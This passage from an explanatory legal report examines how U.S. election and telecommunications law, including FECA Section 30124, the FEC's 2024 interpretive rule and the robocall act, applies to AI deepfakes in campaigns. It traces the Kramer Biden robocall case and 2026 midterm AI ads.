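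Such pictures are much older than AI. Cooksey recalled a 1950 mailer for which Senator Joseph McCarthy's staff combined two photographs to show Senator Millard Tydings talking with Earl Browder, the former leader of the American Communist Party. People quickly recognized the picture as a fake, but Tydings still lost his seat. If the broad reading is correct, a candidate's campaign that did this to an opponent today would violate part (a), whether or not it used AI.

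### Defamation, damage and parody

The Institute for Free Speech's *REG 2023-02* (2024), a comment from an advocacy group that opposed the petition, argued that Public Citizen was really describing defamation, a false statement that harms someone's reputation. It cited a 2014 federal case in Virginia over photographs the defendant had altered in Photoshop. A candidate who sues has to show "actual malice", meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded the truth. The maker of a deepfake normally knows that it is false. The Institute said that candidates can already respond in a familiar way, by sending demands to the sponsor and the broadcasters and then going to court if necessary.

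The option of suing for defamation does not settle what part (a) means, because one act can violate two laws. The false accusations on Muskie's letterhead, which led to the ban, could also have been defamatory. Neither remedy is certain to help before an election, since courts take time and the FEC needed more than three years to close the case over Gloria Matta Tuchman's letter. The argument is stronger as a description of the FEC's job. Congress gave the agency a ban on a particular kind of deception to enforce, but no general responsibility for candidates' reputations.

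The Institute also thought "damaging" was too vague a standard for political speech. It asked how the FEC could decide whether the Fauci images were damaging when that depends on what the viewer thinks of Fauci. The question is fair for those images, but two of the Institute's other examples are weaker.

One was a chatbot that a super PAC built to imitate Dean Phillips, a Democratic presidential candidate. Part (a) would not have applied to the super PAC in any case. The other was a January 2024 call that used a fake of President Joe Biden's voice to tell people not to vote in New Hampshire's Democratic primary. The Institute doubted that the call damaged Biden, because he and his party had opposed holding that primary. But his supporters were running a write-in campaign there, so the call seems to meet the FEC's test of an intent to suppress votes for the candidate.

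Parody is a more practical problem, because officials can disagree about what counts as parody. The Institute cited the musician Kid Rock, who published materials for a supposed Senate campaign and called them a parody meant to promote his concerts. Three FEC commissioners voted to dismiss the resulting complaint, while the agency's lawyers and another commissioner treated the materials as a serious campaign. The FEC already has to make such judgments, since fraud requires an intent to deceive. A broad reading of the law would require many more of them, and a campaign unsure how the FEC would rule might drop a joke that the law permits.

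A campaign could avoid that risk by adding an AI label, but the Institute expected many speakers to refuse because a label would weaken their message. It also noted that the FEC has no power to require one. The petition treated a label as a defense and did not request a mandate, but 51 Democratic members of Congress wanted the FEC to require labels on ads with AI-generated content. Part (a) bans a type of fraud, so it offers little support for a general duty to label.

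### Do pending bills show that the power is missing?

Cooksey argued that several bills in Congress that would expressly give the FEC power over deceptive AI content were evidence that it lacked the power already. This is weak evidence, because legislators may also introduce a bill to remove doubt about an existing power or to extend one. Two of the bills he cited would cover any person who distributes certain deceptive content. Congress would need to pass a bill like these to cover super PACs even if Public Citizen were right about candidates.

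The FEC's own requests for legislation are similar. In December 2022 it asked Congress to extend the ban to everyone who falsely claims to act for a candidate, and to remove the requirement that the matter be "damaging". Campaign Legal Center and Protect Democracy explained that the second change would matter because a fake election official who tells voters that any criminal conviction bars them from voting for life does not damage a particular candidate. The requests show that the FEC recognized limits on who can violate part (a) and on what kind of message counts, but not whether it thought that a fabricated clip speaks for the person it depicts.

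Congress's refusal to enact a similar program counted against the agency in *West Virginia*, but that agency was claiming an extraordinary power over the economy. Public Citizen's claim was far smaller, since it wanted to add a type of ad to an existing ban on candidates' misconduct.

### What a court would probably do

Under *Loper Bright*, a court would choose between the two readings itself. As Cooksey emphasized, Congress authorized the FEC to make rules "necessary to carry out" FECA. It did not ask the agency to define what counts as speaking for another candidate, so a regulation adopting the broad reading would probably stand only if the court agreed with that reading.

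The broad reading has some support in the text. Part (a) uses the phrase "for or on behalf of", and judges usually try to give each word a separate meaning. If "on behalf of" describes an agent, then "for" might describe someone who speaks in another person's place. But lawyers often pair near-synonyms, and this phrase is a common pair. The section's heading also refers to "campaign authority", and the court in *Prall* relied on the same idea when it interpreted part (b). The FEC explained in 2002 that the ban is aimed at false claims of campaign authority. A court need not defer to that explanation, but more than twenty years of consistency would give it some weight.

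Courts have two other reasons to favor the narrow reading. Knowing and willful violations can be crimes, and courts tend to resolve serious doubts about a criminal law in the defendant's favor. They also prefer to avoid interpretations that raise difficult constitutional questions. Cooksey argued that a ban on deceptive AI ads would restrict political speech because of its content and would probably fail strict scrutiny, since less restrictive measures are available. Public Citizen replied that its proposal covered only fraud, which the First Amendment does not protect. The proposal's exemption for labelled clips helps, because a campaign could keep the clip and add a label. But Public Citizen's reply repeats the dispute over the statute, because it depends on whether a false clip in an honestly attributed ad is fraud in the constitutional sense or only a lie about an opponent. A judge who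 adopted the narrow reading would not have to resolve that constitutional question.

For these reasons, a court deciding the second example in the table would probably reject the broad reading. Public Citizen would have a better chance with an ad that gave viewers other reasons to think it came from Smith, such as Smith's logo and a disclaimer too small to notice. That ad would probably violate part (a) on the narrow reading too.

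## What did the Federal Election Commission decide, and can it enforce the law?

The FEC has never chosen between the broad and narrow readings of part (a). In September 2024 it declined to write a regulation on deepfakes and announced that Section 30124 applies to fraud committed with any technology. It said it would apply the law to particular technologies case by case, but seven months later it no longer had enough members to decide cases.

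### From deadlock to public comment

When someone petitions the FEC for a new regulation, the commissioners first vote on whether to publish the petition and ask for comments. Even that step takes four votes. No more than three of the six commissioners may belong to the same party, so neither party can act alone.

At a ten-minute meeting on June 22, 2023, Commissioner Ellen Weintraub moved to publish Public Citizen's first petition, but the motion failed 3–3. The FEC's *Minutes of an Open Meeting of the Federal Election Commission* (2023) show that Shana Broussard and Dara Lindenbaum voted with Weintraub, while Sean Cooksey, Allen Dickerson and James Trainor voted no.

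Although the vote followed party lines, Gersony (2023) reported in *FEC says it doesn't have authority to regulate AI content* that one Democrat and one Republican had questioned the agency's authority over AI. All three Democrats voted yes, so the one with doubts still wanted to hear from the public. Dickerson, who held the narrow reading, told the meeting that he had fully supported asking Congress to extend the FEC's jurisdiction.

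Several members of Congress wrote to the FEC on July 13 to say they were disappointed. Public Citizen filed its second petition the same day, and on August 10 the commissioners voted 6–0 to publish it, according to the FEC's *Certification* (2023). The Republicans had not necessarily changed their minds about the law. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Campaign Finance Policy* (2024) notes that the discussion that day suggested at least some commissioners still doubted that the agency had the power to regulate AI ads, or that the ban on fraudulent misrepresentation was a suitable way to do it. The petition was still pending for most of a year after the comments were in.

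### The votes of September 19, 2024

The three Republicans moved first, with a draft dated August 8, 2024, that would have rejected the petition and explicitly adopted the narrow reading. The FEC put the draft on the agenda for August 15 and again for August 29, but postponed it both times. On August 28, Cooksey and Lindenbaum said they were working toward a "consensus resolution", as Bloomberg Law reported in *US Election Officials to Decide on Rules for AI-Created Ads* (2024).

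Two Republicans and two Democrats produced the compromise. The agenda for the FEC's *September 19, 2024 open meeting* (2024) lists two documents that Broussard, Dickerson, Lindenbaum and Trainor submitted on September 10. One was a new notice that rejected the petition but left out the Republicans' endorsement of the narrow reading. The other was an interpretive rule.

Torchinsky and Roberts (2024) reported in *FEC Issues No New Rulemaking in the use of AI* that the FEC voted 3–1 against a new rulemaking, with two abstentions, then 5–1 for the notice and 5–1 for the interpretive rule. Both are lawyers at Holtzman Vogel, the firm that had argued for the narrow reading. The FEC cannot act on three votes, so the 5–1 vote on the notice must have disposed of the petition. Cooksey wrote that he had supported the notice, and the other four supporters presumably voted for their own draft, so Weintraub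 likely cast the vote against it.

The Federal Election Commission (FEC)'s regulations allow it to reject a petition for many reasons, including lack of authority, lack of resources and a preference for deciding cases individually. In its notice, the FEC reasoned that Public Citizen wanted an interpretation specifically for AI, while the statute already covers every means of committing the fraud. With this reasoning, the FEC avoided Public Citizen's main question, which was whether inventing an opponent's words is the kind of fraud the statute forbids.

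### What the interpretive rule settles

In its one-page interpretive rule, the FEC describes Section 30124 and its own regulation as technology-neutral. It explains that a person can commit the fraud with AI, a forged signature, an altered document, "false statements, or any other means". The legal question, the FEC says, is whether someone "fraudulently holds himself or herself out" as acting for another candidate or party.

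That confirms the result in two of the earlier Jones and Smith examples, the one with the fake account and the one with the cloned voice that asks for donations. Hardly anyone had disputed the result in either example.

The rule does not resolve the disputed example, in which Jones's campaign runs a fake clip of Smith with an accurate disclaimer and no AI label. The phrase "holds himself or herself out" favors the narrow reading, because a campaign that names itself as the sponsor is not ordinarily presenting itself as its opponent. But the FEC completed that sentence by quoting the statute and did not explain what it means to act "for" another candidate. A supporter of the broad reading could also point to "false statements" in the list of means, though this is weaker evidence because the list describes ways to commit the fraud, not what makes something fraud.

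The FEC said that the rule "does not bind the Commission or any members of the general public". Like any interpretive rule, it has no legal force of its own, so the FEC would still have to show that a campaign violated the statute. The rule also does not require campaigns to put AI labels on their ads.

Even a nonbinding rule can give people notice, which matters because Cooksey, Dickerson and Trainor had insisted in earlier cases that the FEC must make the law clear before enforcing it. A campaign that uses AI to impersonate its opponent can no longer plausibly claim that it thought the technology made a legal difference. But a campaign that discloses its sponsorship of a fake quotation has a much better defense, because it can argue that the FEC considered this question for more than a year without answering it.

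### How the commissioners explained it

Cooksey presented the decision as a refusal to regulate. He argued that the FEC lacked both the authority and the technical expertise to do so. He thought that there were too few examples of AI in federal campaigns to justify a rule, and that a bad rule would burden the campaigns that had the least money. He also expected watermarks, detection software and companies' voluntary standards to help voters identify AI content. According to Torchinsky and Roberts, he warned reporters not to misinterpret the interpretive rule, which he said created no new prohibition.

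He also objected to a Federal Communications Commission plan to require notices about AI in broadcast political ads, telling the agency in June 2024 that the plan would intrude on the FEC's jurisdiction. Three days later, Weintraub wrote to the agency that its expertise could be useful.

Two of the Democrats who had negotiated the compromise, Lindenbaum and Broussard (2024), described it more warmly. In *Statement of Commissioners Dara Lindenbaum and Shana M. Broussard on Interpretive Rule*, they called it an "important and bipartisan step" that provided clarity before the election, but also a small piece of the puzzle. They were particularly worried about false messages aimed at narrow groups, such as Black voters or residents of swing states, and they doubted that a foreign government or other rogue actor would obey a labelling rule as a candidate might. They hoped Congress would pass broader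 legislation.

Lindenbaum and Broussard did not say whether a fabricated quotation with an honest disclaimer breaks the law. The Congressional Research Service inferred from the meeting's discussion that most commissioners thought they lacked the power to issue broader rules on AI. If so, that majority included at least one Democrat, and the petition would have had difficulty winning approval even without the Republicans' opposition.

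When the FEC released the drafts, Public Citizen's co-president, Robert Weissman, complained in *FEC's Spineless 'Compromise' Proposal Leaves U.S. Elections Vulnerable* that the interpretive rule resolved "a question that was never in doubt". After the vote, Common Dreams' *'Spineless': Democracy Watchdog Condemns FEC Refusal to Act on Election Deepfakes* quoted criticism that the agency had "utterly failed to deliver" a clear rule.

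Weissman was right that the technology had never been the issue, but he acknowledged that the compromise left the real question open. That was better for Public Citizen than the Republicans' August draft, which would have put the FEC on record against the broad reading. Under the compromise, Public Citizen could still file a complaint arguing that a particular deepfake violated part (a), and Weissman said it would do so when suitable examples appeared.

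### Deciding case by case

An FEC case usually starts with a complaint. The accused can respond, and the commissioners then vote on whether there is reason to believe that a violation occurred. If they find there is, staff can investigate. The commissioners vote again on whether there is probable cause, whether to accept any settlement and, if talks fail, whether to sue. Each of these decisions requires votes from four commissioners, and a deadlock usually ends the case without settling what the law means.

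The promise to proceed case by case was doubtful from the start for the one type of ad in dispute, which combined a fabricated quotation with an honest disclaimer. Three of the six commissioners had just proposed to declare such ads generally lawful, so a complaint about one could not have won the four votes it needed unless one of the three changed his mind.

The FEC can also issue an advisory opinion, an answer to someone who asks whether a planned activity is legal. A campaign could have asked for one on its deepfake ad. But an advisory opinion needs four votes too, and few campaigns would want to announce that they planned to fake an opponent's words.

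According to Cooksey, the FEC had not considered any enforcement matter or advisory opinion involving AI as of September 2024. It could decide cases for only seven more months, and no FEC decision on AI content is publicly known. The closest known case concerned robocalls by Campaign for a Conservative Majority, and Dickerson and Trainor explained the disagreement over it in their 2025 statement. The case involved a recording of Donald Trump, not a clone of his voice.

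### The loss of the quorum

Soon after adopting the interpretive rule, the FEC lost its quorum, the four members it needs to conduct official business. Cooksey resigned, and President Trump fired Weintraub. Dickerson left when his term expired on April 30, 2025, reducing the commission to three members. Trainor resigned on October 3 to run for Congress in Texas, and only Broussard and Lindenbaum remained.

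Senate Majority PAC, a Democratic group, sued the FEC for not acting on its complaint. In the FEC's *Defendant Federal Election Commission's Notice of Lack of Quorum* (2026), the agency's lawyers told the court that without a quorum it could neither investigate the complaint nor defend itself against the suit, because each required four votes. It also could not hold meetings, adopt rules, impose fines or issue advisory opinions.

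Complaints kept arriving, and in March 2026 Broussard, then the chair, wrote that the FEC had 195 pending enforcement matters, up from 190 the previous December (NOTUS, *The FEC's Investigation Backlog is Growing*, 2026). Some of the stalled investigations had begun in 2022 and 2023, so the agency was already slow before it lost its quorum. By December 2026 the backlog had passed 300. *FEC on the Cusp of Regaining Quorum as Senate Prepares to Vote* (Greenwood, 2026) reported that roughly a third of the cases were nearing the five-year limit for seeking civil penalties.

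Complaints about ads from 2026 will not reach that limit until 2031, but for a candidate targeted by a deepfake, the deadline that matters is election day. In July, Representatives Mike Lawler, a Republican, and Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, made a request to the FEC about AI, according to CBS News' *Weeks before Election Day, the nation's campaign finance regulator can't enforce the* (2026). The FEC could not have adopted a rule or opened a case in response, even if both remaining commissioners had wanted to.

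### What works without a quorum

Section 30124 and the rules on disclaimers and financial reports stay in force when the FEC cannot meet. The FEC's staff still publish the financial reports and flag problems such as excessive contributions, but they cannot penalize anyone for a suspected violation.

The Justice Department can still prosecute crimes under FECA without waiting for the FEC to refer a case. It has pursued deceptive political fundraising before, in *United States v. Prall*. A person who clones a candidate's voice to steal donations would therefore risk prosecution under part (b), and probably under ordinary fraud laws too.

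Criminal law is much less useful against a campaign that discloses its sponsorship of a deepfake. Prosecutors would have to prove beyond a reasonable doubt that the campaign knowingly and willfully broke the law. The defense could reply that half the FEC's members had called such ads lawful in 2024 and that the agency had never decided otherwise. Prosecution also raises a concern about independence because the attorney general serves under a president who leads one of the parties, whereas Congress gave civil enforcement to an agency that neither party can control alone.

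FECA offers a third route, which may be easier to use while the FEC lacks a quorum. If the FEC does not act on a complaint within 120 days, the person who filed it can sue the agency, as Senate Majority PAC did. If a court finds the failure to act unlawful and the FEC does not comply with its order within 30 days, the complainant can sue the alleged violator directly. Without a quorum, the FEC can neither defend the first suit nor comply with the order. In principle, a candidate could use this route to get a judge to decide whether a deepfake of an opponent violates part (a). But she would have to wait four months before suing the FEC, so a complaint about an ad from September would not produce a ruling before November. The court in the first suit would also have to accept that an agency's delay is unlawful even when the agency has no power to act.

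### AI ads in the 2026 midterms

Cooksey's argument that federal campaigns made little use of AI no longer held by the next election. Advertisers spent $137 million on 220 ads that used AI through October 11, 2026, according to press accounts of figures from the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising. Those totals do not show how many of the ads deceived anyone. The Washington Examiner's *AI deepfake ads invade midterm election campaigns* (2026) reports that campaigns used AI almost exclusively to attack opponents, but that the attacks ranged from realistic fakes to talking animals.

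The most prominent example came from the Texas Senate race. Citizens for Sanity, a Republican political action committee (PAC), spent six figures on ads with a deepfake of the Democratic candidate, James Talarico. The deepfake showed him in a dress, singing a 15-second parody of "Favorite Things" about his love for transgender children.

Section 30124 would probably not apply to this ad even if the FEC had all six members and adopted the broad reading. Part (a) would not apply to the PAC unless it was acting as a candidate's agent, so a campaign's allies in any race can avoid part (a) by having a PAC that isn't the candidate's agent run the ad. Part (b) covers only requests for money. The PAC could also argue that nobody would mistake a song parody for a real performance.

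Talarico's Republican opponent, Ken Paxton, is a candidate, so part (a) does apply to him. In *AI campaign deepfakes are starting to draw legal threats*, Walker (2026) cited him as an example of a candidate using hyperrealistic ads and reported that he had combined real and inaccurate statements from Talarico. Viewers have more trouble detecting a partly true mixture than a complete invention. On the broad reading, the invented parts could violate part (a) if the ad had no AI label. On the narrow reading, the ad would be lawful as long as it was not presented as coming from Talarico's side.

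The dispute between Representative Derrick Van Orden of Wisconsin and his Democratic opponent, Rebecca Cooke, raises the same question. In August, Van Orden posted a video on X in which an AI-generated Cooke said she wanted to "take advantage of as much corruption as possible" and give free healthcare to "every illegal alien". Cooke had never said this. On September 30, her lawyers sent him a cease-and-desist letter over a "pattern of posting misleading AI-generated videos". He responded with another AI-generated video, of a duck in a Democratic Socialists of America T-shirt yelling "cease and desist".

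Van Orden posted the August video under his own name, so the narrow reading would protect him. On the broad reading, the result would depend on whether he meant people to believe it. He could call the clip satire, since candidates do not usually say they want as much corruption as possible. Cooke could answer that the line about healthcare resembles a real policy position, and that a realistic video makes it easy to believe. An FEC with a quorum could have investigated his intent. A lawyer's letter has no force unless a court backs it, so Van Orden could mock it at little risk.

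Two other ads show that the use of AI reveals little about whether an ad violates Section 30124. In a Republican House primary in Kentucky, an ad showed Representative Thomas Massie in a romance with two Democratic congresswomen. Some of the footage looked realistic, but the ad began by disclosing that it was satirical and made with AI, so it would probably be lawful on either reading. In the Democratic Senate primary in Texas, critics accused Representative Jasmine Crockett of using AI in an ad to make her crowd look bigger. If she did, the ad was misleading about her popularity, but it did not impersonate anyone.

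### A commission of four

In February 2026, Trump announced two Republican nominees to the FEC, Ashley Stow and Andrew Woodson. The Senate did little with the nominations until after the November election. In that election, Democrats won control of the chamber from January 2027, which gave Republicans a reason to confirm the nominees before then. Greenwood (2026) reported in *Former Republican FEC Officials Push Senate to Confirm Trump's Nominees* that former Republican commissioners had warned the majority leader, John Thune, that Democrats could thwart the nominees "indefinitely".

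The Senate Rules Committee held a hearing in mid-November and approved both nominees on December 1. *Trump's FEC Nominees Will Finally Get a Senate Vote* (Greenwood, 2026) reports that the vote followed party lines. The full Senate was due to vote on the evening of December 7 on a list of more than 100 nominees, including these two, who appeared likely to be confirmed. As of that morning, the FEC had lacked a quorum for more than 19 months, its longest lapse ever.

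Confirmation would give the FEC exactly four members, two from each party. Since it needs four votes to act, a single commissioner could block any rule or case. In 2024, the full commission could adopt the interpretive rule over one member's objection. The new members would also join an agency that is losing experienced staff. The FEC estimated that it had lost about 229 years of institutional knowledge through departures in the 2026 fiscal year alone.

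The commissioners would have good reason to start with the roughly 100 cases closest to expiring, most of which predate the current wave of AI ads. A complaint about a 2026 deepfake might wait a long time, and would then succeed only if all four commissioners agreed that part (a) covers it. If any commissioner left before the Senate confirmed another, the FEC would lose its quorum again.

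## Why did the robocall law reach AI voices?

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone, radio and television services, responded to a deepfake of a candidate in 18 days, while the FEC spent 14 months on Public Citizen's second petition. The FCC had a much easier statute to apply. The Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 restricts calls that use an "artificial or prerecorded voice", so the FCC only had to decide that an AI-generated voice is artificial.

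### The New Hampshire calls

On January 21, 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of likely Democratic voters got a call from a voice that sounded like President Joe Biden's. The voice used his catchphrase, "What a bunch of malarkey", and told them to "save your vote for the November election". Voting in a primary does not prevent anyone from voting in November.

Steve Kramer, a political consultant, wrote the script. According to the FCC's *Forfeiture Order* (2024), a street magician he knew cloned Biden's voice for $150 using Eleven Labs software. Kramer then hired Voice Broadcasting, which placed 9,581 calls using equipment from its affiliate, Life Corporation. The carrier Lingo Telecom put at least some of them onto the public telephone network.

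Kramer also faked the caller ID. He searched the FEC's public filings for the treasurer of a super PAC that was asking Democrats to write in Biden's name, and had Voice Broadcasting display her phone number. The treasurer was Kathleen Sullivan, a former chair of the state Democratic Party. The message ended by telling people to call the same number to stop getting calls, so strangers began phoning Sullivan while she was out to dinner. She spent that night and the next day trying to correct the message.

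The magician went public a month later, and Kramer then admitted his part, saying he had wanted to prompt regulation of AI. Kramer had worked for Representative Dean Phillips, who was challenging Biden for the nomination, but said he had acted without Phillips's knowledge (Perkins Coie, 2024). If so, he was not acting as a candidate's agent, and Section 30124 was of little use.

### Why the step was short

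The 1991 Act makes it unlawful to call a home line with an artificial or prerecorded voice without the "prior express consent" of the person called, unless an exemption applies. A similar ban covers cell phones and emergency lines (Orrick, *FCC ruling determines AI calls are subject to TCPA regulations*, 2024). A person who gets an unlawful call can sue for $500, and a court can triple that if the caller broke the law knowingly or willfully.

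On February 8, 2024, the FCC released a unanimous declaratory ruling, a formal statement of how existing law applies. The ruling, *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers from Unwanted Robocalls* (2024), confirmed that the robocall law's restrictions cover AI-generated voices. Inside Global Tech (2024) reported that they apply even if a live agent operates the software to make it seem that a person is talking.

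The FCC lets callers use AI voices under the same restrictions as other artificial voices, according to *FCC Extends Regulatory Reach Over AI* (2024), a law firm's client alert. A pharmacy, for example, can use one to remind customers about prescriptions if they have agreed to such calls. The alert corrected many headlines that said the FCC had made AI robocalls illegal.

The Act reached AI voices even though technology-specific laws like it usually become outdated. Its word "artificial" describes any voice that isn't human, whatever machine produces it. Computers could already produce crude speech in 1991, so a cloned voice is a far better version of something the text covered from the start.

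The Act also applies to any caller, so the FCC did not have to decide whether Kramer was anyone's agent. Because the ban depends on consent, it also doesn't matter whether the message was false, was meant as a joke or was believed by listeners. Even a cloned voice that reads out the correct polling hours can break the law if it calls people without their consent. This ban doesn't cover a live call from a person, even one who lies to voters.

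The robocall ban generally applies regardless of a call's message, which makes it easier to defend under the First Amendment as well as easier to apply. Political consultants challenged the restriction on robocalls to cell phones, and in 2020 the Supreme Court struck down an exception for calls collecting government debts because it favored one kind of message over others. The Court left the ban itself in force.

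An earlier case shows how little a call's content matters under the 1991 Act. In August and September 2020, John Burkman and Jacob Wohl sent out recorded calls warning that police and debt collectors would use the personal information of people who voted by mail. Telecompetitor reported that the FCC accused them of making 1,141 calls to wireless phones without consent. The final fine was $5.1 million, according to In Compliance Magazine, which also noted that the recordings gave both men's names. The FEC usually treats an honest statement of the source as evidence against fraudulent misrepresentation, but under the 1991 Act it did not excuse calling people without their consent.

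Burkman and Wohl broke the law without using AI. The FCC did not strictly need its AI ruling to reach Kramer's message either, because the message was a recording and therefore "prerecorded" however he had made the voice. The ruling matters more for software that holds a conversation and generates each sentence during the call. Nothing in such a call is recorded in advance, so the Act applies only if the voice is "artificial".

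### A fine for the caller ID

The FCC charged Kramer under the Truth in Caller ID Act of 2009, not the 1991 Act. The 2009 law forbids causing misleading caller ID information to be sent "with the intent to defraud, cause harm, or wrongfully obtain anything of value". The agency did not explain its choice, but the charge was simple to prove because Kramer had told investigators that using Sullivan's number was "a deliberate move by me".

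A caller-ID violation does not depend on what the caller says. The FCC used the cloned voice mainly as evidence of intent to defraud. It identified three falsehoods: that Biden had recorded the message, that a primary vote would cost people their vote in November, and that calling Sullivan would get them off the list. It did not have to show that anyone had acted on them. The FCC also found that Kramer meant to harm Sullivan by sending her a stream of pointless calls. That finding alone would have satisfied the Act's intent requirement, even if he had read the script in his own voice.

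FCC staff checked 3,000 of the 9,581 calls. The agency set a base penalty of $1,000 for each call checked and doubled it because the misconduct was intentional, egregious and harmful, for a total of $6 million. It proposed the fine in May 2024. Kramer confirmed by email that he had received the notice, but he did not contest it, and the FCC imposed the full amount on September 26.

One of the five commissioners, Nathan Simington, dissented for a reason unrelated to AI. He questioned whether the agency could impose fines at all after *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), in which the Supreme Court held that people the Securities and Exchange Commission accuses of fraud have a right to a jury before they pay civil penalties. He was still voting against FCC fines the following February (Ledbetter, 2025, *FCC Proposes Almost $4.5 Million Fine for Illegal Robocall Scheme*).

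In December, Insurance Journal (2025) reported that Kramer had refused to pay. If someone ignores a fine, the FCC can refer the case to the Justice Department, which must sue to collect. The department sued Scott Rhodes, who had made thousands of calls with false caller IDs, and won a judgment of nearly $10 million in Montana. No such suit against Kramer is publicly known.

The FCC had more success with the carrier, Lingo. Its rules require carriers to vouch for a caller's right to use the number displayed, and Lingo had given spoofed calls the highest level of assurance without checking. The agency proposed a $2 million penalty and settled in August 2024 for $1 million, with Lingo also agreeing to stricter checks on customers and caller IDs. Jessica Rosenworcel, then the FCC's chair, wrote that Lingo paid.

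Lingo had far more reason to cooperate than Kramer did. In February 2024, the FCC had told other carriers that they could block all of Lingo's traffic if it failed to deal with illegal robocalls within 48 hours, and a phone company cannot survive such a block for long. Kramer was a consultant and had much less to lose by ignoring the FCC's notices, at least until someone sued to collect the fine.

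### The criminal trial

New Hampshire prosecutors charged Kramer with voter suppression, a felony, and impersonating a candidate, a misdemeanor. A Belknap County jury acquitted him of every charge on June 13, 2025, although he had admitted creating the calls, according to New Hampshire Public Radio's *Political operative who admitted to creating fake Biden robocalls found not guilty* (2025). Kramer later said he had faced 22 counts.

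Prosecutors alleged that the message suggested people who voted in the primary could not vote in November (Ramer, 2025, *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden*). Kramer argued that the primary was a meaningless straw poll because the Democratic National Committee had not approved it. He also denied impersonating a candidate, since the recording never named Biden and Biden was not a declared candidate in the primary.

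Juries do not give reasons, so we cannot know whether these arguments persuaded anyone. But they show how a law can fail even when everyone agrees on who made a deepfake and how. The prosecutors had to prove beyond a reasonable doubt what the message meant and whom it impersonated, questions that do not arise under the 1991 Act.

### The Voting Rights Act suit

The League of Women Voters, its New Hampshire branch and three voters who had received the calls sued Kramer and the three companies in March 2024. They relied on the 1991 Act, two state laws on political calls, and Section 11(b) of the Voting Rights Act of 1965. Section 11(b) makes it illegal to "intimidate, threaten, or coerce" a person, or try to, for voting or attempting to vote.

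The two calling companies argued that the message was at most misinformation, which Section 11(b) does not cover. Judge Steven McAuliffe disagreed and let the case continue (U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire, *Order*, 2025). He reasoned that the call was designed to make voters afraid of losing or weakening their November vote, and that a threat need not involve violence. All three voters had recognized the fake and voted anyway, but the law also forbids attempts.

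This interpretation goes further than calling a cloned voice "artificial". McAuliffe relied on a New York court's rulings about the robocalls that Burkman and Wohl sent in 2020. Those calls warned of police and debt collectors, so the threat is easy to see. Kramer's message mentioned no punishment. It is a threat only if "save your vote" implies that each voter has just one vote to use.

McAuliffe also counted the statement that voting in the primary would help Donald Trump as a threat. This is much less convincing, since campaigns constantly tell people that voting a certain way will help the other side. He was deciding only whether the legal claim was plausible enough to go forward, and no trial followed.

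Courts also disagree about whether private citizens can sue under Section 11(b). The Justice Department's *League of Women Voters of New Hampshire v. Kramer* (2024) records that the department filed a statement in the case supporting private plaintiffs' right to sue. If only the attorney general can enforce the section, voters would depend on the government to bring such a case.

The plaintiffs dropped their claims against Lingo by agreement in March 2025. On May 29, the court approved a settlement in which Voice Broadcasting and Life Corporation agreed to a plan for preventing similar calls, according to the League of Women Voters' *Federal Court Approves a Consent Agreement To Protect Citizens* (2025).

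Kramer never appeared in the civil case, and by defaulting he conceded the facts alleged against him. In her *Report and Recommendation* (2025), Magistrate Judge Talesha Saint-Marc of the U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire recommended ruling against him on all four claims. She assumed, without deciding, that private plaintiffs can sue under Section 11(b). She also explained that his acquittal did not protect him, because the civil claims arose under different statutes and required less proof.

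She awarded each voter $500 under the 1991 Act and $2,000 under the two state laws, then tripled the total to $7,500 because Kramer had acted knowingly and willfully. The Voting Rights Act added nothing to the damages. One of the state laws requires recorded political messages to name their sponsor. The other forbids knowingly misrepresenting the origin of a campaign call. Like Section 30124, it forbids a kind of impersonation, but it applies to anyone, not only candidates and their agents.

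The court entered judgment on November 21, 2025, ordering Kramer to pay the $22,500 and barring him nationwide from several practices, including running robocall campaigns that intimidate voters. Saint-Marc had rejected the plaintiffs' request for a general order to obey the laws in question because it would be too vague to enforce, and listed the forbidden acts instead. Kramer told a reporter that he would not pay and that the suit was a publicity stunt.

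The judgment against Kramer bans him from, among other things, making automated election calls with a recording altered to make someone appear to say something they didn't, without that person's consent. The 1991 Act has no such rule, because it requires consent only from the person who answers the phone. A court can punish Kramer for contempt if he violates the judgment, but the ban applies only to him.

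### What the 1991 Act leaves out

A campaign could in principle get its supporters' consent to automated calls and then play them a fake recording of an opponent. The Act would not stop this, because it does not require the opponent's consent. The Act also does not apply when someone posts the same recording on social media.

Political campaigns may also make prerecorded calls to landlines without consent, according to an FCC guide that the calling companies cited. All three voters had received Kramer's call on a landline. McAuliffe did not decide whether the exemption applied. He noted that even an exempt call must give people a working way to refuse further calls, and that sending them to Sullivan's personal phone "plainly fails" that requirement. A caller who displayed a real number and provided a working opt-out would have had a stronger defense. The landline exemption may also help explain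 why the FCC preferred the caller-ID law, which did not require it to distinguish landlines from cell phones.

The Act's ban on unconsented calls does not require a caller with consent to reveal that a voice is artificial. In *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers From Unwanted Robocalls*, published in September 2024, the FCC proposed requiring callers to disclose an AI-generated voice at the start of the call. Unlike the February ruling, this would have created a new duty, so it required rulemaking.

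The February ruling lost some of its force in June 2025, when the Supreme Court decided *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates v. McKesson*, a case about unwanted faxes under the 1991 Act. Many district courts had treated the FCC's interpretations of the Act as binding, because direct challenges to FCC orders go to the appeals courts under a separate statute. Six justices held that a district court hearing a private suit must interpret the Act for itself, giving the agency's view only appropriate respect. Judicial deference to agencies had already ended elsewhere, and the decision ended it in these suits too.

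Courts would probably uphold the reading of "artificial" that covers AI voices. A defendant could argue that a cloned voice is not artificial because it comes from recordings of a real person. But a judge would find it hard to call the voice natural when a computer produced the sound and the person never spoke the words.

The court in New Hampshire ruled against Kramer under the Act five months after *McLaughlin*, but it did not test this argument. Saint-Marc did not analyze the word "artificial" because Kramer had conceded the facts by defaulting. The calls were also prerecorded, which would have been enough to bring them under the Act.

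Another FCC interpretation may be more vulnerable. The Act applies to whoever "initiates" a call but does not define the word. The FCC has said that this can include a company that did not dial the number but was deeply involved in the call, and that it matters whether a calling service knowingly let clients use its platform unlawfully. McAuliffe relied on this interpretation in March 2025 when he refused to dismiss the claims against the two calling companies. Since *McLaughlin*, judges have been free to read "initiate" more narrowly. A narrower reading could protect a company that sells AI calling software. The person harmed would then have to pursue the company's customer, who may be as hard to collect from as Kramer.

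### The plan to label political ads

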